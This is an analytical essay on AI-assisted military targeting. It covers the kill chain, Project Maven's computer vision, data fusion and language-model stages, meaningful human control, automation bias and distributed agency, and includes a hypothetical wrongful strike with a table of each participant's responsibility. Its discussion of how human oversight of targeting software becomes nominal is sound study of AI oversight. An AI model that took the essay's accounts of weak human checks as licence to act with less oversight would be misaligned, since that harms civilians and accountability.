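# Distributed Agency and Trial and Error in AI-Enabled Warfare, and the Problem of Human Control

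## The targeting process and the meaning of human control

Military targeting involves choosing what to attack and how, then finding out what the attack did. Armed forces have always divided this work among many people. Over the past decade they have also moved parts of it into software, which sorts sensor data, labels possible targets and ranks ways of striking them. The United States used such software on a large scale in the war with Iran that began on 28 February 2026. By most accounts people still approved the strikes, but they saw only what reached them through a long chain of analysts, databases, AI models and suppliers. Lawyers, engineers and officers disagree about whether such approval amounts to control over the use of force. This is harder to settle because armed forces keep changing these systems while using them in combat.

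### One strike in six stages

Soldiers call the sequence from finding a target to striking it and assessing the result the kill chain. A typical strike from NATO's 1999 air campaign over Kosovo shows how it works. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Find, Fix, Track, Target, Engage, Assess* (2000) describes the route the information took. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting* and a joint manual from the U.S. Department of Defense (2018) set out what staff do at each stage. Suppose the target is a mobile missile launcher.

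Commanders redirect a U-2, a high-flying reconnaissance plane that is on its way to photograph something else. It sends its images to Beale Air Force Base in California, where analysts notice what looks like a launcher. This find stage yields only a potential target, which the staff may still discard, keep watching, pass to slower planning or put on the no-strike list.

To fix the target, the staff turn sensors on it until they have confirmed what it is and know its position closely enough to aim a weapon. They also estimate how long it will stay vulnerable, since a launcher can drive off. They then track it. If the sensors lose it, the staff have to fix it again, and may first have to find it again.

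The decision to strike is made in the stage that doctrine calls "target". By then the data have reached the air operations centre in Vicenza, Italy, where staff validate the target by checking it against the commander's objectives, the law of war, the rules of engagement and the no-strike list. They also estimate the harm to nearby people and property, choose a suitable aircraft and weapon, and obtain approval. Validation relies on target vetting, a separate check that the intelligence behind the target is accurate and current. A target can appear to meet every legal rule even if the record behind it is years out of date.

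In the engage step, the centre sends the order to an aircraft already circling near the target, and the crew must receive and understand it. In the assess step, staff study images of the result and decide whether to strike again. Assessment can take far longer than the strike. After the Kosovo war, a full count of destroyed Serb vehicles required experts on the ground to tell real vehicles from decoys.

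Even without AI, a strike was the work of people in different places. In 1999, the plane was over the Balkans, the analysts were in California and the commanders were in Italy. Information from a new image sometimes reached a waiting aircraft in as little as 12 minutes, and General John Jumper, then head of the US Air Combat Command, wanted to cut that to under 10 minutes.

The launcher is a case of dynamic targeting, which handles targets that turn up during operations. Deliberate targeting involves much the same work but is slower, with planners usually looking 72 to 96 hours ahead. The U.S. Air Force acknowledges that speed raises the risk to civilians and friendly troops, because hurried staff have less time to coordinate and may give less thought to matters such as fuse settings or the direction of attack. The stages can also overlap, and a single aircraft with both sensors and weapons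 may complete all six. The model has spread beyond the United States, and Ukraine's Ministry of Defence lists the same six stages in *What is the kill chain*.

### The decision loop

The kill chain orders the work on one target, while the OODA loop is a more general model of how people decide in any contest. John Boyd, a US Air Force colonel and former fighter pilot, developed it from the 1970s on. In his model, each side repeatedly observes, orients, decides and acts, and the side that does so faster gains an advantage. Raska (2025) recounts in *Mitigating the Risks of AI-Driven OODA Loops in Military Decision-Making* that Boyd came to treat orientation as the core of the loop. Orienting means making sense of what one sees in the light of training, culture and experience, and Boyd thought that wrecking the enemy's orientation mattered more than speed.

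AI clearly helps with observing. Raska worries that commanders will also hand orientation to opaque models trained on past data, gaining speed but losing understanding. White (2026), of the US Army War College, sees the loop collapsing into a straight line from prediction to action. The system acts once a prediction passes a preset confidence score, and the human's role is to choose that score beforehand. White's fielded examples are few and narrow, mostly air defences and the last moments of a drone's flight. In most targeting a person still makes the decision, and the open question is what that person can base it on.

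### Decision support and autonomous weapons

A decision support system is software that gathers information and ranks or recommends options, but leaves the formal decision to a person. An officer who picks a strike option from a list on a screen is using decision support. An autonomous weapon system, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. A common example is the Harpy, a munition that searches for enemy radars and can dive on one without human approval.

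Actual weapons are not always easy to classify. Ingvild Bode, a professor of international relations at the University of Southern Denmark, gives the example of the Kargu-2, a small attack drone, in the policy note *Emerging Norms around Military Applications of AI* (2025). In 2021 a UN panel reported that forces in Libya had used it to attack without human supervision. The manufacturer replied that an operator carries out every mission, though it had earlier advertised the same drone as having an autonomous mode. Bode concludes only that outsiders cannot be sure how such weapons operate, which seems right. *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) finds no agreement, even among officials, on what "autonomous weapons" means, while the Pentagon pushes to add AI to its arsenal.

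Autonomous weapons are spreading. Reports from Ukraine describe munitions that complete the final attack without human approval. In the autumn of 2026, US defense secretary Pete Hegseth proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command, and two months later its planners had near-term deadlines to meet, according to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026).

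Decision-support software now matters as much, partly because it affects so many strikes and partly because it shapes choices before anyone makes them. It can describe a situation, predict what will happen next or prescribe what to do. General Jumper foresaw something similar in 2000, when he said a program would work out the best package of aircraft and weapons to "the 90th percentile of certainty" and the planner would then answer yes or no. The planner would still make the final decision, but would have done little of the reasoning behind it.

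David Deptula, a retired officer who planned much of the 1991 air campaign against Iraq, says in Task & Purpose's *AI is meant to speed up 'kill chain,' not control it* that the critical distinction is between AI that supports the kill chain and AI that controls it. He also names the standard that counts, which is whether people retain appropriate judgment over the use of force. That standard is harder to meet than the distinction suggests, because an officer who approves an AI recommendation in seconds, with no means of checking it, may exercise less judgment than a crew that carefully decides when and where to switch on an automatic defence.

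### In the loop, on the loop, out of the loop

Both kinds of system have prompted demands that a human stay "in the loop". Bode (2025), in *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain*, gives the usual definitions. A human in the loop must authorise each release of force. With a human on the loop, the system can detect targets and fire on them by itself, but a supervisor has a limited time to veto. With the human out of the loop, the system identifies, tracks and attacks targets with no human involvement or oversight.

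"Meaningful human control" requires that people have enough information, time and authority to govern a use of force, not just formally approve it. The phrase comes from the international debate on autonomous weapons of the mid-2010s. Heather Roff and Richard Moyes gave an early statement of it in a paper for the campaign group Article 36, written for a UN meeting of experts in Geneva in April 2016. At that time, the debate was mainly about the last step, when a weapon releases force.

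Governments adopted the idea of human control but made it less precise. Principles that a UN expert group agreed in 2019 refer to "human-machine interaction". In 2023, participants at a summit in The Hague called for human oversight of AI systems, and a US declaration that year referred to senior officials overseeing military AI capabilities. By then the concern had widened from weapons to military AI in general. Bode regards the commitment to human control as a soft legal norm that states broadly accept, but finds that nobody has specified how much control is enough.

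In Bode's view, practice has been filling the gap for decades. At least 89 states operate air defence systems, and since the 1960s designers have automated more and more of their functions because incoming missiles leave so little time to respond. Operators often have nothing useful to do until they suddenly have a few seconds to decide. Bode connects these conditions with failures in which crews shot down civilian airliners or friendly aircraft. Armed forces have their longest experience of supervising automated fire in air defence, so it is relevant to other weapons even if, as a navy might argue, a ship under missile attack is a special case. That experience gives little reason to trust a veto that operators have only seconds to use.

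The concept of human control widened in two further ways. Regulators outside the armed forces adopted the human in the loop as a general remedy for problems with automated decisions, though Bode notes that they often didn't account for the skills and weaknesses of the people involved. In military debates, some researchers turned to life-cycle control, which means human control at every stage of a system's life, from design and data to testing, use and retirement. They reason that the engineers who choose the training data and the analysts who label it have already narrowed what the final operator can decide.

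The UN expert group's negotiating text of 2026 lists specific measures for human judgment and control. At a UN meeting in Geneva in June, Bode (2026) read these measures as an attempt to rule out "nominal" control, in which people appear to perform a legal or safety function but lack the time, information or mental capacity to do it. Bode's main example was decision support, where operators have the final say over targets. One cause of nominal control is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output over one's own judgment or contrary evidence.

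### Project Maven

Current targeting software relies mainly on three technologies. Computer vision finds and labels objects, such as vehicles or launchers, in images and video. Data fusion merges feeds from many sensors and databases into one picture, usually a map. Language models, which learn from large amounts of text, answer questions in ordinary language, summarise reports and draft plans. Project Maven, the Pentagon's best-known AI programme, added the three roughly in that order.

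The Pentagon's Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team started Maven in 2017. US drones over Iraq and Afghanistan had recorded more video than analysts could watch, and some of it went unreviewed, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. Maven was meant to use computer vision to scan the footage first and flag what analysts should review. Google, an early partner, withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested. Some staff at Clarifai, another supplier, also refused the work. The journalist Katrina Manson, who has written a history of the project, told Democracy Now! that a US colonel won over Clarifai's leaders by arguing that greater precision would bring better results in battle.

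Palantir, a data analytics company, joined the programme soon after Google left and built the Maven Smart System, now the programme's main platform. It puts the feeds on one map and lets a user go from a detected object to a strike order without changing programs. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, a US Army corps using the system needed about 20 people to match the performance of a celebrated Iraq war targeting cell that had more than 2,000.

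Project Maven began in the office of the under secretary for intelligence. In 2022 the Biden administration divided it between two agencies. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency produced the computer-vision models, while the Chief Digital and AI Office paid for the platform's licences and managed its text functions. On 9 March 2026, nine days into the Iran war, Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered that all oversight of the Maven Smart System move to the Chief Digital and AI Office. He also made the system a program of record, which gives it a lasting place in the defence budget.

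In November 2024 Palantir and Anthropic agreed to bring Anthropic's Claude onto classified networks, and it became the language model inside Maven. In 2026 the Pentagon demanded the right to "any lawful use" of Claude. Anthropic refused to give up its restrictions on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous lethal weapons, and in March the Pentagon designated the company a supply chain risk, which obliges contractors to remove Claude from their Pentagon work. By then US forces were using Claude in the Iran war. Military contractors expected the removal to take months, according to GZERO Media's *How AI is being used in the Iran war*.

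According to CSIS, US forces struck more than 1,000 targets with Maven's help in the first 24 hours, ten times what had been possible before Maven. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, gave a figure of 2,000 targets within 96 hours in a sworn declaration. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports a White House count of more than 13,000 in the first 38 days, or about 340 a day. None of these figures separates the targets that software proposed from those that planners had listed before the war, so they show the pace of the strikes but little about who chose which targets. They also do not show that the choices were right. On the first day, a US cruise missile hit a primary school in Minab.

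In 1999, an officer in Vicenza could have given a fair account of who decided to strike the launcher. For one of those 13,000 targets, that account might have to include a model from one agency, a platform from Palantir, a language model whose maker was in dispute with the Pentagon, an old database entry and an officer with a screen, so it is unclear who or what decides. Maven's models, data feeds, suppliers and overseers have also all changed since 2017, some of them during a war, which raises the question of whether people can keep control of a system that they keep changing as they use it.

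## What it means for agency to be distributed

Some researchers say that no single participant decides on a strike. In their view, the capacity to decide and act arises from the interaction of people and technology, not from either alone. They call this distributed agency. The idea comes from science and technology studies, which examines how people and machines shape each other, and Ingvild Bode has applied it to military AI. Researchers are still developing the idea. *Who acts?*, a June 2026 conference paper, calls agency "under-theorised" in this area, and Bode's research project on the subject, *HuMach. Human-Machine Interaction* at the Center for War Studies, runs until July 2028.

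### From control to agency

Bode starts from the anthropologist Laura Ahearn's definition of agency as "the socioculturally mediated capacity to act". The word "mediated" is important because what people can do depends on their training, rank, language and tools. An officer with a map, a radio and a legal adviser has a different capacity to act from the same officer without them.

In an essay for *Myth, Power, and Agency* (2025), by Csernatoni, Broeders and colleagues, Bode argues that the word "control", which suggests that influence runs only from person to machine, leaves out the machine's effect on the person. Software that sorts and ranks takes over some of its users' thinking as well as some of their labour, so it affects what they notice and which options they consider.

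Bode draws on two older ideas. Actor-network theory, a school of sociology, uses the word "actant" for "whoever or whatever takes part in the process". An actant need not be able to think, so the term covers a model that detects launchers, the analyst who reads its output, and the no-strike list. The theorist Karen Barad goes further and places agency in the relations between participants. Lucy Suchman's *Agencies in Technology Design* quotes Barad: "Agency is not an attribute but the ongoing reconfigurings of the world." As Suchman explains elsewhere, Barad thinks that separate things result from "cuts" that people make in a web of relations. By this reasoning, an investigator who draws a line between "the operator" and "the system" has already chosen where to look.

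The argument about targeting requires only that inspecting each participant alone will not reveal what they will do together. It does not require Barad's more radical claim. The same officer and the same model can produce different strikes depending on whether the screen shows a confidence score and how long the officer has to read it.

Bode places ways of working on a spectrum from mostly human to mostly machine agency. A team that can examine each detection for as long as it likes is nearer the human end than a team that must clear a queue quickly. Time pressure, too much data and automation bias push practices towards the machine end. Bode suggests that armed forces map their practices on this spectrum and then decide which they can accept. More machine agency may matter little when sorting data but a great deal when nominating targets.

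Peter Layton describes a shift in Israeli targeting in Gaza in RUSI's *Human-Machine Teaming’s Shared Cognition Changes How War is Made*. Staff reportedly approved as targets people whom a system called Lavender had identified as suspected members of Hamas, often after about 20 seconds. Foot soldiers were easier to find than commanders and soon dominated the attack lists. Layton suspects that this helped push the army towards a war of attrition, though its leaders might have fought that way anyway. The change in the lists is a better example of distributed agency, because it seems to have come from both the system's ability to find foot soldiers and the staff's trust in it.

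The spectrum has no unit of measurement, and its machine end is hard to define. In *Human-machine Interaction in the Military Domain and the Responsible AI Framework*, Bode and Nadibaidze trace any "AI agency" back to programmers, workers who label data and people whose data trained the model, all of them invisible by the time someone uses it. "Mostly machine" is therefore best read as meaning that earlier choices by people who are now absent outweigh the judgment of the people using the system.

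### What a system gives its users and takes away

An affordance is something a tool makes possible for its user, and a constraint is something it makes harder or rules out. Bode finds both in decision support. The affordance is that an analyst can look for patterns in more data than any staff could read, and the constraint is that the analyst loses context. Suppose a system flags a phone that moves between three suspected fighters' houses every night. The analyst could not have found that phone by hand, but the record of its movements does not show that its owner is a nurse, which a neighbour would have known.

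Better software could reduce the loss, for instance by adding a hospital's staff list to the data. It would not eliminate the loss, because someone has to think of adding the list first.

### The case against dividing the work

Armed forces usually describe the relationship as human-machine teaming. The guiding principle, set out in a 2018 British defence ministry concept note, is to assign tasks according to what people and machines each do best. For example, the machine processes the sensor feeds and the officer judges what they mean. One US Army official hoped for a formation "more capable than the sum" of its human and robotic parts.

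Engineers have drawn up lists of this kind since at least the 1970s, headed "men are better at, machines are better at". Sidney Dekker and David Woods objected in 2002 that such lists presume fixed strengths and weaknesses. Handing one part of a job to a machine changes the rest of the job. If a machine takes over monitoring, the person's new job is to catch its rare mistakes, and people are bad at staying alert for rare events. They also get less practice at the work that would help them recognise a mistake. Csernatoni and colleagues include Bode's complaint that these findings, some of them four decades old, have had little influence on the debate about military AI.

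Pfaff (2026) gives a similar warning in *From Reliability to Fit*, published by the US Army War College. AI is useful because it relieves people of mental work, Pfaff points out, but the same relief makes them less competent. Pfaff cites an argument by John Zerilli and co-authors that AI can be most dangerous when it is most reliable, because frequent failures keep users watchful. A system with few errors may still do less harm overall, even if its users miss most of them. But the argument shows that a reliability score for the model alone is a poor guide to how the model and its users will perform together.

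Supporters of teaming can point to the US Army corps that used Maven to match a far larger targeting cell. This is strong evidence that a smaller staff can produce as much, but it does not settle whether that staff would catch as many errors.

Part of Bode's objection is that military planners tend to treat these difficulties as faults that better technology will fix, for example by making a model easier to interpret. Bode would have them first decide what the person is there to do. Someone whose job is to correct errors needs other sources to check against, while someone who must answer for the result also needs the authority to prevent it.

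### Autonomy as a property of arrangements

Jutta Weber and Lucy Suchman (2016) reached a similar position from the debate about autonomous weapons. In *Human–machine autonomies*, they set out to widen the unit of analysis beyond the weapon itself. They argue that people produce automation through particular practices and can therefore intervene, and they reject the picture of automation as an inevitable advance that people can only observe.

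Suchman (2016) argued in *Situational awareness and adherence to the principle of distinction* that autonomy is a capacity that particular arrangements of people and technologies make possible. For example, adding an interpreter to a patrol lets the same soldiers do things they could not do before. Suchman presented this argument to the same UN meeting for which Roff and Moyes wrote on meaningful human control.

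Suchman still distinguishes people from machines. Human autonomy means directing oneself in situations the rules don't cover, and military rules never cover every situation. Suchman argued that machine autonomy requires designers to specify unambiguously the conditions for each action. The law requires soldiers to distinguish civilians from combatants, but a 1977 treaty essentially defines a civilian as someone who is not a combatant, and no programmer can turn that into a recognition rule.

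Language models now act on loosely worded instructions that nobody has reduced to rules, so the need for full specification no longer separates machines from people. Suchman's practical question does not depend on that difference. We can still ask what room any arrangement of people and machines leaves for a person to take responsibility.

### Distributed cognition in a targeting staff

*Fighting with Data* (Pfaff, 2026), from the War College, examines how a staff and its software come to know things, with the aim of helping the US Army out-think its enemies. It starts from Edwin Hutchins's study of ship navigation, in which sailors take bearings, pass them on and plot them on a chart. The crew, instruments and chart together produce the ship's position, and no single sailor does the whole computation.

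Pfaff describes targeting in the same way. The Army's manual lists 26 roles, and Pfaff examines seven of them, including the commander, the intelligence officer and the military lawyer. Some contributions are pooled, as when analysts merge intercepted signals, images and informants' reports into one estimate. Others come in sequence, since nobody can strike a target before someone has found it. Others depend on each other, as when a strike needs munitions and its results determine what the supply staff send next. Because each participant handles only part of the process, the others may not be able to see an error that one of them makes.

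Pfaff illustrates what AI adds with an example in which a model flags some armoured vehicles as too widely spread for defence and too irregularly spread for attack. The soldiers on duty suspect a feint, or an attempt to protect something valuable nearby. They adjust the model to look for radio signals and supply movements that would fit either explanation, while the model checks past reports for precedents. As evidence comes in, the model's assessment of the enemy's intent changes. The model would not have run that search without the suspicions of the soldiers, who might have dismissed the formation if it had not been flagged.

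Scholars disagree about whether such a system knows anything. The philosopher John Searle imagined a man in a room who answers questions in Chinese by following a rule book, without understanding a word. Hutchins replied that the room as a whole knows Chinese. Ronald Giere and Barton Moffatt instead argue that systems can produce knowledge but only people can hold it. A person multiplying large numbers needs pencil and paper, for example, but only the person knows the answer.

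Pfaff finds their view appealing but sees a gap in it. The man in the room can learn how the rule book works, but the staff using a neural network often can't trace how it reached its output. A commander's new dependence on software differs from the old dependence on a staff, because a commander can ask a staff officer for reasons and judge the reply.

Pfaff still ends by giving machines the "puzzles", which have a right answer, such as identifying a vehicle, and leaving people the "mysteries", such as an enemy's intent. This division of labour looks much like the lists that Dekker and Woods criticised, although Pfaff wants staffs to check in every decision cycle whether the whole arrangement still suits the battlefield.

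### Does software have agency at all?

A sceptic can object that software has no intentions. A hammer affects the shape of a table, but nobody says that it shares agency with the carpenter. At the UN in June, Bode defined human agency as "the intentional capacity to take actions and affect outcomes", and a targeting model seems to have none by that standard. Layton, by contrast, calls human-machine teams "truly new actors" in war. In *Automation, Co-Agency, and Distributed Responsibility*, a study of therapy, Kropp and Renner (2026) attribute "purposively intended" action to both people and machines.

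The sceptic is probably right that "agency" is the wrong word for what the software has. If agency requires intention, then only people have it here, although both they and the software influence the decision. But the hammer is a poor comparison, because targeting software affects which targets an officer sees, in what order and with what label, whether or not it intends anything.

Another objection is that a commander decides. In the Army doctrine that Pfaff describes, the commander does keep ultimate authority over attacks, though he or she may delegate it. But commanders can't choose options they never received or weigh facts that someone left out. The objection is more useful as a reminder that commanders do much more than approve options. They set the objectives and the pace, and they can decide whether to use the software at all.

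The more serious worry is that describing agency as distributed excuses people. If a hundred people and six programs produced a strike, each person can blame the others, and an organisation could certainly abuse the idea in this way. But blaming only the last person in the chain also excuses everyone earlier. Bode borrows Madeleine Clare Elish's term "moral crumple zone" for an operator who takes the blame for a process they barely influenced, much as the front of a car absorbs a crash.

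An account of distributed agency should separate causal share from moral responsibility. A participant's causal share is the extent to which the outcome depended on what that participant did. Moral responsibility also requires that the participant could understand the situation and act otherwise. A model can have a large causal share and no responsibility. Sharing influence with machines does not lower the standard for people. Suchman argues in *Intervening in the 'rise' of the lethal autonomous weapon* that because human action is increasingly inseparable from technology, people urgently need to put deliberation back at the centre of decisions about life and death.

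### A test for each participant

One can apply this distinction by asking, for each participant, whether a different act would have changed the outcome and whether the participant could have known that.

In a hypothetical strike, a force was hunting rocket launchers at night when a vision model labelled a truck in a village yard as a launcher, with a score of 0.83. The truck was a drilling rig that an aid group was using to dig a well. A year earlier, a worker labelling training images had tagged many such rigs as launchers, following a guide that did not mention rigs. A week before the strike, an engineer had lowered the minimum score for displaying a target from 0.9 to 0.8 because staff had complained about missed launchers. The commander allowed four minutes per target, although analysts had warned twice that this left too little time to consult a separate database of aid work, and the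 analyst on duty did not open it. The approving officer saw the word "launcher", but not the score or any sign that the check had been skipped. An aircrew fired, killing three well-diggers, while a second crew waited nearby with the same orders.

| Participant | A different act | Would it have changed the outcome? | Could the participant have known? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labeller | Tag the rigs correctly | Probably | No, the guide did not mention rigs |
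| Vision model | Score the truck below 0.8 | Yes | No, it had no data on aid work |
| Engineer | Keep the threshold at 0.9 | Yes | Partly: more false alarms were likely, but not this one in particular |
| Commander | Allow more time | Probably | Yes, after two warnings |
| Analyst | Open the database and report the well | Yes | Yes, but with very little time |
| Approving officer | Refuse, or ask for more checks | Yes | Hardly, from that screen |
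| Aircrew | Hold fire | No, the second crew would have fired | No, the rig looked like a launcher from the air |

An inquiry would naturally begin with the approving officer, who could have stopped the strike but had little reason to. The commander and the analyst have the most to answer for, and the analyst was working within the commander's time limit. The model affected the outcome, but there is no point in questioning it. Its error traces back to whoever wrote the labelling guide, who is not listed in the table.

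The aircrew's "no" reveals a flaw in the test. Each crew could say that the other would have fired, so neither made any difference. The test therefore has to consider the crews together, since the well-diggers would have lived if both had held fire. The aircrew's real defence is that they could not have known. The test also has to count only actions that a participant could reasonably have been expected to take, or the list will grow to include the truck's manufacturer. And "could have known" has to cover what a person could have found out by asking, or people will benefit from staying ignorant.

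The table was easy to fill in because the strike is hypothetical. After a real strike, investigators would have to establish whether and when an engineer had changed a threshold, and what the officer's screen showed that night. In June, Bode urged governments to require consistent documentation, with channels for reporting concerns and risks along the chain of command. Without such records, investigators may be able to examine little beyond the actions of the officer who approved the strike and the crew who fired.

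## How a target passes through data, models and people

Much about Maven remains secret, including how many strikes it has aided, but interviews and public demonstrations show fairly well how a target moves through the Maven Smart System. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco 2024) describes how the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, whose exercises shaped the system, uses it to work through the kill chain. CSIS describes what users see on the screen during that process. Suppose the system picks up a long vehicle that could be a missile launcher or a mobile crane, parked beside a warehouse.

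### From sensor feed to label

The vehicle first appears in a sensor feed. In 2024 US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, fed Maven data from 179 sources, and the number has grown since. Such sources include drone video, radar images, intercepted communications and written reports. Before Maven put this data on one map, analysts gathered it from several systems that could not exchange data, and sometimes from printouts. Truthdig's *Palantir’s ‘Workflow’ of AI-Directed Death* describes a demonstration in which a Pentagon official shows how users can switch each type of data on or off. A map like this can look complete even where no sensor was collecting data, and later users may not be able to tell whether a field was empty or simply not observed.

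A computer-vision model then searches the images and puts a yellow box and a label on what it recognises. As in the hypothetical strike on the drilling rig, people who are now absent have already labelled the training images, set the threshold and chosen the categories. If the categories include launchers and trucks but not cranes, the model will either leave a crane unmarked or put it in the wrong category. If it labels the crane a launcher, the analyst sees a box and the word "launcher", but no sign that the model has no category for cranes.

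It may be hard to find those people later. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) reports that several contractors worked on Maven's models, which they first trained on thousands of hours of drone footage from Somalia. Probasco counted at least 21 companies that helped build the Maven Smart System, and some interviewees put the number as high as 70. ECS Federal, a contractor, added and dropped companies as needs changed. After Google's contract ended in 2019, the Maven team kept using Google's algorithms while another company maintained them. Apple bought that company in early 2020 and stopped the work, according to *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of Katrina Manson's history of the project.

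Swapped, missing or extra training labels can make a model considerably worse without any obvious sign, according to the technical notes to *Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain*, an interactive study from July 2026 by Airwars and the AI Now Institute. Guillaud (2026) quotes this warning in *Comprendre les défaillances de la chaîne d’élimination automatisée*. Weather, shadows and an unusual viewing angle can also cause errors. The notes, drawing on Manson, add that Maven's accuracy can fall below 30% on unfamiliar terrain or in uncertain conditions. In Democracy Now!'s *Anatomy of an AI Kill Chain*, an interview about the study, Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute puts the accuracy of military AI more generally at 30 to 60%.

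These figures are difficult to interpret because an accuracy of 30% could mean that the model missed most of the real launchers, which endangers the troops they fire at, or that most of the boxes it drew were wrong, which endangers anyone inside them. Kraus specifies that more than half of the detections in Maven's first deployments were wrong. Even so, during one raid an algorithm detected a person hiding in the bushes whom all the human screeners had missed.

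Shabibi reports that Maven also detected a vehicle that human observers had missed during the 2019 US special forces raid on the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria. Most of the surveillance was on the compound, and the vehicle was nearby. The ground commander then called in an attack, which killed two men and blew off the right arm of a third, Barakat. He told NPR that they were farm labourers driving home from an olive press. The US military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review. Identifying the people in a detected vehicle requires other evidence.

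### From label to target

The system adds that other evidence when it merges the detection with what else is known about the place. For the vehicle by the warehouse, this might be an intercepted message, an informant's report or an entry in a target database. The Defense Intelligence Agency oversees two such databases, and the move from the older one, MIDB, to the newer one, MARS, is late, according to The Decoder. An old entry can look as current as a new one in the merged picture, which is relevant to the school strike in Minab.

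Merging can also make evidence look stronger than it is. If the database lists the warehouse as a military depot, an analyst has more reason to believe the vehicle is a launcher. The launcher then becomes a reason to believe the warehouse is still a depot. The next user sees two facts that agree, although each was partly inferred from the other. Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) argues that integrated interfaces hide several layers of processing, which makes it hard for operators to question where data came from.

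Translation can also introduce errors. Khlaaf cites an Associated Press investigation into Israel's use of language models on intercepted Arabic. In one case, a model translated a word for "payment" as "payload", which put people on a target list. Somebody caught the mistake, but a user who had only the translation and did not read Arabic would have had little reason to look for it.

An analyst then reviews the label, a step that CSIS says Maven makes "quick and straightforward". If the analyst accepts the label, later users see a launcher that a person has confirmed. Any remaining suspicion that it might be a crane is lost unless the software has a place to record it and someone fills it in.

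The system then ranks the aircraft or other units that could carry out the strike. In the Pentagon's public demonstrations, users compare them by time to strike, distance and fuel. None of these three measures reflects how sure anyone is that the vehicle is a launcher. The interface also includes the positions of friendly forces and civilians, and somebody had to decide how much each factor should count in the ranking. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, says this work used to involve eight or nine systems, with people moving detections from one to the next. The transfers wasted time, but each probably also gave another person a chance to notice something odd.

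An officer might then ask the language model which launchers have moved in the past week and what the enemy seems to be planning. Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer for Maven at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, told Manson that the models can take in thousands of detections and find patterns over time. An unnamed official at the agency credited them with a fivefold increase in targeting speed, on top of a tenfold increase from computer vision. Palantir's documentation lists tools for analysing uploaded documents and building assistants, and the company has shown AI agents analysing detections from another firm's software. A language model that receives a detection as text has to reason from the word "launcher", because it cannot look at the vehicle again. If the vehicle is actually a crane, the model could still write a sensible summary of the enemy's plans that counts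 it as a launcher.

### Approval and assessment

Maven then sends the strike request up the chain of command. The commander who decides and the lawyers who advise may not see what the analyst saw. Probasco notes that Maven restricts data and changes the interface according to a user's role and security clearance. This protects secrets and lets allies use the same system, but some users may not see information that would make them doubt the target.

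Drawing on conversations with Palantir in May 2026, Rozouvan reports in *Palantir streamlining software and personnel role towards automated targeting* that a person can approve a target and leave the system to connect the sensor to the weapon. In trials, a soldier on the ground approved targets and passed them on from a phone or tablet.

Even more information can be lost when one army passes a target to another. From May 2022, the 18th Airborne Corps often used Maven to send Ukraine targets under the name "points of interest", which was meant to avoid suggesting that the United States was fighting Russia directly. The corps sent 70 targets on some days and 267 on its busiest. According to Kraus, the packages often contained an elevation, a time stamp and a slightly imprecise location. With such a package, the Ukrainians knew where to look, but they had to either find out for themselves what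 was there or trust the Americans.

After the weapon hits, users watch the effects through the sensor feeds and store a damage assessment in the system. A picture of a burnt-out vehicle may show that the weapon worked, but not that the vehicle was a launcher. If the assessor records "launcher destroyed", the files will list the original mistake as a success, which could mislead anyone who uses them to train or test the next model.

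The files may not even show whether AI was involved. *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026), a joint investigation by Airwars and *The Independent*, quotes a spokesperson as saying that the US military has "no way of knowing" whether it used AI in specific airstrikes. If so, the military cannot count how often a wrong label led to a wrong strike, or show that this is rare.

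### The case for speed and completeness

The military's first reply to criticism of AI targeting is to point to the limits of manual work. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who founded Project Maven, says that analysts used to spend about 97% of their time gathering data and 3% analysing it. The satellite company Maxar told CSIS in 2022 that a single analyst would need 85 years to review one day of its imagery. Analysts can miss both launchers and families when footage goes unwatched. Probasco adds that errors could enter the manual process at many points, from collecting data to matching munitions with targets.

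Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads Central Command, says AI does in seconds work that used to take hours or days, so leaders can decide faster than the enemy can react. He also says humans will always make the final decisions. Retired general Joseph Votel told Task & Purpose he favours using AI in target selection because it can go through far more data than people can.

Some of Maven's developers go further and argue that it saves lives. In 2021 a US drone strike in Kabul, in which Maven played no part, killed ten civilians. One member of the Maven team wrote that the victims would have lived if opposition at Google had not delayed the use of AI on drone feeds. Another, who had witnessed a friendly-fire attack in 2011, told Manson, "The machine can't be worse than a human." A Google engineer who opposed the project complained that people who say it will save lives never explain how. Kraus answers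 that AI could spot civilians people overlook, but finds the overall effect unclear because commanders may strike more often if striking becomes easier.

That assessment seems fair. The case is strongest for finding things, since a person can't read 179 feeds. It is weaker for identifying them, which depends on the underlying labels and records.

### *Anatomy of an AI Kill Chain*

Airwars, a group that documents civilian harm in war, and the AI Now Institute built their study around a fictional strike. Real systems are too secret for outsiders to trace in detail, but Airwars says advanced militaries already use the kinds of AI in the story, including in Ukraine, Gaza and Iran. The study divides the strike into six stages: sensors and data, surveillance, intelligence and identification, selection, strike, and assessment.

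In the story, an army is watching a town across the border. Its software flags twelve sites of unusual activity in a month, including a disused community centre where unmarked trucks come and go. From then on, the army tracks every phone that enters the centre. The automatic translation of a text message from one phone contains the words "launching soon", which trigger an emergency procedure. The analyst doesn't speak the local dialect, and the duty translator is unavailable.

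Telecoms records link the phone to a 30-year-old man called Christo. Another program rates residents from 1 to 10 on how likely they are to belong to the opposing army, and treats anyone who scores 7 or more as a member. Christo scores 7. The analyst has three minutes to review the evidence, skips some of it and confirms the rating. Drone software then classifies four people loading crates as "military-aged males" from their size and gait, and the analyst recommends a strike.

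Whoever set the threshold at seven decided Christo's status long before the phone entered the building. The translation has an even worse effect because, if "launching soon" is a mistranslation, it also triggered the procedure that leaves the analyst almost no time to discover the mistake.

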